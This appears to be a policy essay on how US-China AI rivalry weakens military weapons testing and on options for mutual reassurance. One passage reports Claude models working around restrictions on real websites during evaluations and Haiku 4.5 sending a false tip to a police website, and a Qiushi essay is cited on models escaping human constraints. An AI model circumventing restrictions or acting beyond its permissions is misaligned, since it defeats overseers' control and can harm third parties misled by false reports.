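In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace, probably because firms that meet repeatedly can reward each other's restraint only if they can see it. This qualifies the earlier finding that ignorance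 of capabilities is safest.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) places two models of international races in the same tradition, those of Stafford and colleagues (2022) and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024). Both concern how uncertainty, information and rivalry can reward risky deployment or too little spending on safety.

Fernández Domingos and Han then tested the idea on people. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But an unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The risk fell only on the player who took it, as it mostly does with a faulty weapon. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and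 after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

In the planned tests, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not make people play more safely, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The clearest was that people imitated their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one.

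Players who were ahead tended to choose more safely, though this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and fell short in another. It also did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. If officials behave similarly, a lead might encourage caution in a military that already tests carefully but have little effect on one that usually rushes. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the results are weak evidence until someone replicates them.

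### What operational testing catches

Developmental testing checks whether a prototype meets its technical specifications, and the manufacturer often does it. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops use the finished weapon. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that the law keeps the manufacturer out of operational tests. The Pentagon usually can buy only a small part of its planned order, often 10 per cent, until Congress has received the results. The defence secretary can still go ahead after a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter, but Congress will know about the problems.

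Congress set up the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after several weapons had failed badly, including the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. A Marine quoted by POGO said that as many as half the rifles failed in some fights. The rifle had worked well enough with its original gunpowder, and a 1967 congressional inquiry mainly blamed a change of powder that test data did not support.

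That kind of mistake is easier to make with AI because developers change software far more often than armies change gunpowder. Testers also need many trials to find rare errors. Suppose the Army wants to be 95 per cent sure that a drone attacks the wrong kind of object on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Even if the drone makes no mistakes during the tests, this takes about 3,000 flights. At 20 realistic flights a day, the tests last 150 days. If a new model replaces the old one every 30 days, each version gets only 600 flights, which can rule out error rates above about one in 200.

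Testers can reuse some of what they learned about the previous version and run millions of simulated flights. But a simulator contains only the camouflage and decoys its programmers thought of. The Marines who hid in cardboard boxes got past an AI camera because the software had not encountered that tactic before. A real enemy will also try unfamiliar tactics, and will keep changing them after testing ends.

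### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated. He also ended its support from contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the results in the first half of 2026. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the civilian positions the office was authorised to fill:

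| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

A letter from several members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) gives the starting figure as 126, from another part of GAO's report. GAO's table may leave out units that Hegseth abolished. Depending on the starting figure, the testing office lost between about two-thirds and three-quarters of its positions within weeks, and it had recovered only some of them by January. Positions in air and land warfare, which presumably cover most drones, fell from 33 to 11.

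The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of their tests. Even with the shorter list, the January staffing level means nearly four programmes per position, compared with about three before the cuts.

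GAO found that staff had been assigned more programmes than they could handle, or programmes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) mentions gaps in electronic warfare, a serious problem for drones that must work under jamming. The office also lost access to its test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. Staff warned GAO that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

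A separate gap is in oversight of the "middle tier of acquisition", a procurement route that lets the Pentagon field new weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts using this route, and its staff feared that the services could use it to avoid operational tests. The law does not explicitly place these efforts under the office, so GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

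Outsiders can now see less of what the office finds. By 31 July 2026, its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The Pentagon had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation affected testing.

### Treating tests as obstacles

The AI strategy of January 2026 went further than the staff cuts by changing how officials should think about risk. Hegseth told them to treat decisions about risk "as if we were at war". He also accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment", though it is unclear what he meant by that.

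He ordered the Pentagon's research chief to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to clear away "blockers", which in his list include test and evaluation. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. For example, an officer who wants to field a new targeting tool can ask it to lift a Pentagon rule that requires six more months of tests. The board cannot waive tests required by law, so the gap in the law on middle-tier programmes matters more than it used to.

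The Department of War also changed what it measures. Every major AI project has to report how fast it deploys its systems, and future funding depends mainly on how much troops use each system and how it affects their missions. The measure of mission effects could include failures, but Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors. A commander could therefore get more funding for a popular tool that occasionally makes serious mistakes.

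Trump's June memorandum calls for tests of security and reliability, as Crowell & Moring note in their client summary. Neither document specifies what officials should do when a test would take longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for getting a new model to the troops.

### The reviews for autonomous weapons

The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

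At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". They also check that the weapon will stop the attack, or prompt its operator for input, if it cannot finish within the time and area the commander intended, and that there are plans for realistic tests. At the second review, they check that those tests took place and that operators can understand the weapon and switch it off.

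Several kinds of weapon need neither review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. Human-supervised defences that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on both what a weapon can do and how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can find and track targets by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that a person still approved each attack. Using it without that approval would require the senior reviews, even if the drone hardly changed.

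Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The brigade chose the formation, but it is unclear whether a drone that then hunts for single tanks nearby is still attacking a group that a person chose.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements, which apply to every weapon within the directive's scope, however the military buys it. Those requirements include new tests after a software change. But the test office sets the standards for these tests and directs much of the retesting, so the 2025 cuts to that office weakened the directive even though its text did not change.

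Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an archive of AI laws. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It is uncertain whether the rule would apply if the Barrier Removal Board set aside part of the directive on its own authority, since the rule mentions only waivers "under" the directive.

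The public learns much less about the reviews than the committees do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the reviews of any particular weapon. Nobody outside the government can therefore count how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped review.

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update of the directive, due by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what he would do to protect troops if the new version shortened testing. Gallego (2026) names American service members first among those at risk. The update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it since then, so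 any changes are unknown.

Congress may write some rules itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate proposal and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon, and describes final passage as uncertain.

### The case for testing in the field

Hegseth's supporters can reply that the old system tested weapons slowly and not always well. The Fire Scout helicopter took six years to get from its first flight to readiness for operations. In that time an AI model becomes obsolete and the enemy's jammers change, so testing that takes as long protects nobody.

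The January strategy proposes "continuous field experimentation", in which troops use a system, report problems within days and receive a corrected version before the enemy can adapt. Users in the field may notice problems that test planners did not consider, such as a control screen that is unreadable in sunlight. Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In his view, soldiers are in more danger when they fight with old equipment than when the Pentagon buys some new equipment that disappoints.

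GAO partly agrees. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes better testing as a crucial part of the Pentagon's own plan to deliver weapons faster. GAO recommended testing in short cycles, involving testers from the start of a programme and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth. The Pentagon has also dismissed most of its testers, which makes it difficult to involve them earlier.

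Field trials are also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a drone loses its way on one flight in ten, a platoon will know by the end of the day. If it mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one once in 5,000 flights, a unit that flies it 200 times has only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. In wartime, a force that launched 10,000 such drones in a week could expect the mistake to happen twice. Because the drones share software, an enemy who discovers what causes the mistake could trigger it in many of them.

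Field experiments also create a loophole. Directive 3000.09 requires the second senior review before "fielding", a word that excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Without that review, a unit could keep an autonomous weapon for months as an experiment but could not lawfully take it into combat.

The best arrangement would probably combine quick trials by troops with independent testers who look for rare, serious failures. Independent testers help partly because their careers do not depend on the weapon's success, whereas a unit that has spent a year promoting a drone may not want to report that it fails. The Army kept praising the pairing of Shadow drones with Apache helicopters even as some units left their Shadows at home.

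### What has gone wrong so far

GAO found a risk that the cuts would lead to troops receiving defective weapons, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because defects can take years to appear and an office that examines fewer weapons will find fewer defects.

The closest thing to a recent example is the Army's new XM7 rifle. The test office found in its latest annual report that the rifle, fitted with its computerised sight, would probably suffer a critical failure during a 72-hour mission. The office then removed the rifle from its list for operational testing and kept only the live-fire tests, as POGO reported in 2025.

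The best-known failures of automated weapons predate the current competition in military AI. In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, much longer than its designers expected. A small rounding error in its timing had grown to a third of a second, so the system searched for an incoming Iraqi missile in the wrong part of the sky. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. A long test under realistic conditions would have exposed the fault. Engineers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack, so faster updates would also have saved the soldiers.

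During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot did not use machine learning, and competition with a rival does not explain these accidents. They show that realistic testing and correcting faults quickly matter, and that an automated weapon can be most dangerous to its own side.

Current AI models have also surprised the companies that build them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and no one detected and reported it for two months. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet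 access for all its internal evaluations.

Two months is twice as long as Hegseth allows for delivering a new model to the troops. The comparison is not quite fair to him. Haiku 4.5 had been available since October 2025, so a longer wait before deployment might not have revealed the problem. Most military uses of such models also don't directly involve weapons. But a tendency to work around restrictions would be a serious defect in Agent Network, whose agents are supposed to help with everything from planning to strikes. The model's developer had trouble noticing this behaviour in its own tests, and a staff officer in a hurry would probably have more trouble.

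### Rivalry, cost-cutting and dislike of bureaucracy

Competition with China is only one possible reason for the weaker testing. When Hegseth cut the test office, he wrote of "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year, about 0.02 per cent of the military budget he later requested for 2027. The Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind the decision. But Hegseth also complained that the office's extra work slowed weapons deliveries, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

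The cuts do not look much like a response to an AI race. They affected tests of rifles as well as drones. The office later restored most of its positions in cyber and space, two fields in which the United States competes intensely with China, but hardly any in land warfare. A general wish for a smaller bureaucracy explains the cuts better. However, Military Times reports that one of the units Hegseth abolished dealt with emerging technologies.

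In the AI strategy, Hegseth explicitly gave the race as the reason for accepting more risk. He may have used it to justify something he wanted anyway, since in November 2025 he had already called speed the Pentagon's "organizing principle" when discussing weapons in general. Even so, it is easier to overrule a cautious tester by arguing about falling behind China than by arguing about saving money.

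The Biden administration faced the same rival but did not weaken testing. In 2023 it launched Replicator, largely to counter China's numerical advantage, and reissued Directive 3000.09 with its reviews and testing rules. The test office oversaw 266 programmes that year, the most in GAO's five-year table. Rivalry with China therefore does not by itself weaken testing. A defender of the race model could answer that the American lead in AI was much wider in 2023, and that the model predicts less safety as the lead shrinks. Because the government changed and the lead narrowed at about the same time, this one case cannot separate their effects.

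Evidence that testing had also weakened in China, under a different political system, would point to rivalry as the common cause. But China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audits. Chinese specialists have published concerns about systems that commanders cannot trust, and Chinese diplomats have warned against the "premature use" of military AI. These statements don't show how the PLA tests its weapons.

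In the laboratory race, players became less careful after seeing an opponent take a risk. Governments usually have to guess whether a rival is taking risks. An American official who assumes that China skips its tests has an excuse to skip American ones. A Chinese official can more easily make the same assumption about the United States now that the American test office's annual reports have disappeared from its website.

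## Whether rivals can reassure each other about military AI

Officials in Washington and Beijing who assume that the other side skips tests of its military AI may be wrong. Rivals have corrected such assumptions before with treaties, hotlines and rules for their ships. Reassurance is harder for a government that also wants a military advantage, because it has to persuade its rival that it will not use that advantage to disarm the rival or take it by surprise.

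A promise about military AI can reassure a rival if it is specific enough to break, the rival can detect a breach, and a breach would bring a penalty. Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly breaking a promise and face a penalty of 30 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above one in three. Satellites can easily provide that chance when the promise concerns missile silos. If the promise concerns software and the chance of detection is only 5 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to deter cheating.

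### Two agreements from 1972

Some promises hold without inspectors because neither side gains much by breaking them. In the 1960s Soviet and American warships shadowed one another closely, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other for practice. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their navies:

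- Ships watching another fleet had to keep far enough away not to endanger it.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Captains had to signal their manoeuvres and show when submarines were exercising nearby.
- Each side had to warn shipping of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead.
- Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

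The agreement did not limit weapons or set a minimum distance between ships. It needed no inspectors, because the captains saw most breaches themselves. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The agreement did not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

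The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year, banned an entire class of weapons and also had no inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. For sceptics of arms control, this is one of the strongest examples of an agreement that binds the scrupulous side and hides the other's cheating.

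Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, captains could see a dangerous manoeuvre, and neither navy gained much from a collision. Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention were easy to hide in a laboratory, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons valuable. Rules for how drones behave near another country's forces resemble the naval agreement, while promises about what military software can do resemble the convention.

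### What governments have promised

Most of the existing promises about military AI are general, and a rival can check very little of what they require.

| Measure | What it covers | Who has joined | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Hardly |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training, and the ability to switch systems off | About 60 countries, but not China or Russia | Only from what members publish |
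| Summits on responsible military AI, since 2023 | General principles for responsible use | 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit | Hardly |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Possible bans and limits | More than 120 countries are parties to the underlying treaty | Depends on the final text |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. France and Britain have made similar commitments. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still detect a launch and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could follow the software's advice without breaking the commitment.

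The American and Chinese leaders gave up little by promising to rule out automatic nuclear launch, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Each side may still learn something from the other's promise. Horowitz expects governments to be less willing to rule out automatic launch if they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. China agreed even though it has more reason for such doubts than the United States does.

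The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The first version, from February 2023, included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed that November did not. Countries that endorse the declaration promise to test military AI throughout its working life. Each country decides what testing is appropriate, so the Pentagon's cuts to its test office in 2025 may not have broken the declaration, but they show that it does little to constrain a government that changes its mind.

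Support from the major powers at the summits has shrunk. The United States and China both backed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the following year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country signed.

The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on inhumane weapons. They work by consensus, so any government can block a result. The expert group's mandate runs to the end of 2026, and it had to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference scheduled for November. A year earlier, the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly committee's resolution supporting the talks. A ban might change little if it used China's 2018 definition, which covers only weapons that nobody could switch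 off.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses, but the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The channel lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to how the American side had staffed the channel.

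Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. In September they set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

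Much about the channel was unsettled that autumn. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, said negotiators still had to decide what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel. The next round of talks was due that month, but it is unclear whether it took place.

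Staffing matters because a hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to war in general. However, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

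Even Bessent's version of the promise would require very little. A general who orders an attack and then lets thousands of drones choose their own targets would still count as involved in launching it. The word "major" would also exclude the small encounters at sea or in the air that are most likely to begin by accident.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors cannot measure a trained AI model the way they can measure a missile. Arms control is weak even for weapons that are easy to measure. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

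Inspectors could check things other than the software itself. Deployments are the easiest to check, because satellites can photograph drone bases and crews at sea can record how close a drone came to their ships. These observations don't show how autonomous a drone is, but inspectors don't need to know that to check whether it obeyed a rule about distance.

**Test practices** are harder to share. Two militaries could compare how many trials they require before fielding a weapon and keep the results secret. If they also described their failures, each would learn how to fool the other's drones. Horowitz adds that safety advice could make a rival's weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. He would look first for something like the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which make the weapons safer without making them more effective, but he admits it is unclear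 how this would work for AI.

**Nuclear command** is a good subject for reassurance because it is what a rival most fears losing. Each country could keep its nuclear communications on satellites and networks that carry nothing else, and tell the other which satellites those are. Outsiders could partly check this by watching the satellites' signals. The Pentagon has been moving the other way. According to Fujimoto and Benz, its 2022 strategy for linking all the services' sensors and weapons included bringing nuclear command into the effort.

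**Computing hardware** is also physical. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has for training and running its best models. But this would reveal little about finished weapons, since a drone needs only a small chip. Beijing would also probably suspect that any count of its chips was meant to help American export controls, because the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

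Some methods could confirm a fact without revealing the secret behind it, which AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* calls structured transparency. For example, a military could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its drone software, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. After a collision, the military could show investigators the program, and they could confirm that it matched the fingerprint, though they could not be sure that the drone had been running that program.

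### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which militaries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. No government has adopted it. If it followed the naval model, it might require notice of large drone exercises, minimum distances from crewed ships, and a call within an hour when a drone goes astray. Horowitz thinks it would work best in peacetime. He considers it useful because a government whose software has failed will find it hard to prove that the result was an accident.

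Some Chinese specialists propose similar measures. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang recommends a procedure for emergencies involving uncrewed equipment. Jiang also suggests that the two countries explore promises not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The promise about uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check than most promises about AI, because a vehicle built for a crew usually looks different from one built to operate without a crew. However, it would not cover Russia and its uncrewed Poseidon torpedo.

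A near miss in 2026 shows both the need for such an agreement and the weakness of promises about human control. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing a CNN report based on anonymous sources, describes how the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, but an analyst had misidentified the cargo. People were involved throughout, so a promise to involve people would not have prevented the near miss. A quick question to Beijing might have helped, if American officers had been willing to ask it and believe the answer.

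Sceptics question whether a state should believe its rival's answer. Suppose a Chinese drone hits an American ship, and the captain thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If it was an accident, Beijing reports it within the hour 90 per cent of the time. If it was an attack, Beijing falsely reports an accident 40 per cent of the time. After such a report, the chance that it was an accident rises from 50 to 69 per cent. A channel can therefore be useful even when the other side sometimes lies. If Beijing falsely reported an accident after 90 per cent of attacks, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

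On the same numbers, the chance of an accident falls to 14 per cent if no report comes. Once a channel exists, silence becomes evidence of an attack, which is dangerous because a junior officer may only have been waiting for permission to call. Clear deadlines and round-the-clock staff would therefore matter more than the wording of the promise.

Sceptics also doubt that China would accept equal obligations. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, expects Beijing to offer some openness about its operations while keeping its capabilities strictly secret and avoiding limits that bind both sides equally. American officials answer to Congress, auditors and the press, so a vague promise is likely to constrain them more than it constrains the PLA.

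Supporters reply that an incidents agreement only has to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. This is a good argument for rules that each side can see the other follow, since a government gives up little by accepting them and can stop if the other cheats, but it is a poor defence of promises about hidden software, especially if a military slowed its own programme in return. Mokry's forecast is mildly encouraging here, because an incidents agreement needs openness about operations.

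### A shared fear of losing control

Governments are more likely to keep a promise that protects them from their own weapons as well as their rival's. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

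*Qiushi* is written largely for Party officials, which makes the essay better evidence of Chinese thinking than a diplomat's speech in Geneva. However, the best-known recent cases of AI escaping its limits were American, so the warning also served as criticism of the United States. The essay announced no limit on Chinese weapons. It matters because it describes a disaster that would hurt both countries. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fear of such a disaster gives each side a reason to be careful, though a bitter enough rivalry can still outweigh that fear.

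On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These topics are not specific to weapons, but most military promises lack disclosure and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and of these only the United States has endorsed the Political Declaration.

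The American position is a serious obstacle. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has been more willing to deal with Xi directly, so a reporting channel between the two countries seems more likely to last than an agreement with independent checks.

### Restraint that a rival can see

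A government can also reassure a rival without an agreement, by choosing weapons poorly suited to the kind of attack the rival fears. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed these forces, so removing them was more convincing than another statement of peaceful intent. But this meant giving up a military advantage, which supporters of overmatch do not want to do.

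In the Taiwan case, the United States might keep an advantage and still offer China some reassurance with weapons of limited range. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Drones and missiles with a range of 300 kilometres could attack a landing fleet from the island, but they could not reach China's missile silos in Gansu and Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away. Foreign engineers can estimate a weapon's range from its size and engine, but they would have to take a promise about its targeting software on trust.

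This restraint would have military drawbacks. American commanders could not use such weapons against more distant ports and airfields. The weapons would also have to be on or near Taiwan before a war began. Chinese missiles could hit them there, and Beijing might regard their arrival as a provocation. The United States would probably still keep its long-range bombers and submarines, so the restraint would only partly reassure China.

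China could make American restraint easier by basing its nuclear and conventional DF-26 missiles separately. The DF-26 is a mobile missile that can carry either type of warhead, so American forces that attacked conventional launchers might destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent by mistake. Separate bases would reduce that risk, but they would also show an attacker where the nuclear missiles were.

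The Pentagon could also resume publishing its test office's annual reports and release as much as possible of any new rules for autonomous weapons. This would show Chinese officials that the United States still tests its weapons, without requiring the United States to trust China. But it would not reassure them about a well-tested weapon that could find their missile launchers.

AI Prospects suggests that countries could compete in offensive weapons at first and switch to defensive ones once advanced AI makes it possible to produce them in huge numbers. An advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to disarm now. But in the first phase China would see only the offensive weapons, and it would have to trust the United States to give up its lead just when that lead had become most useful.
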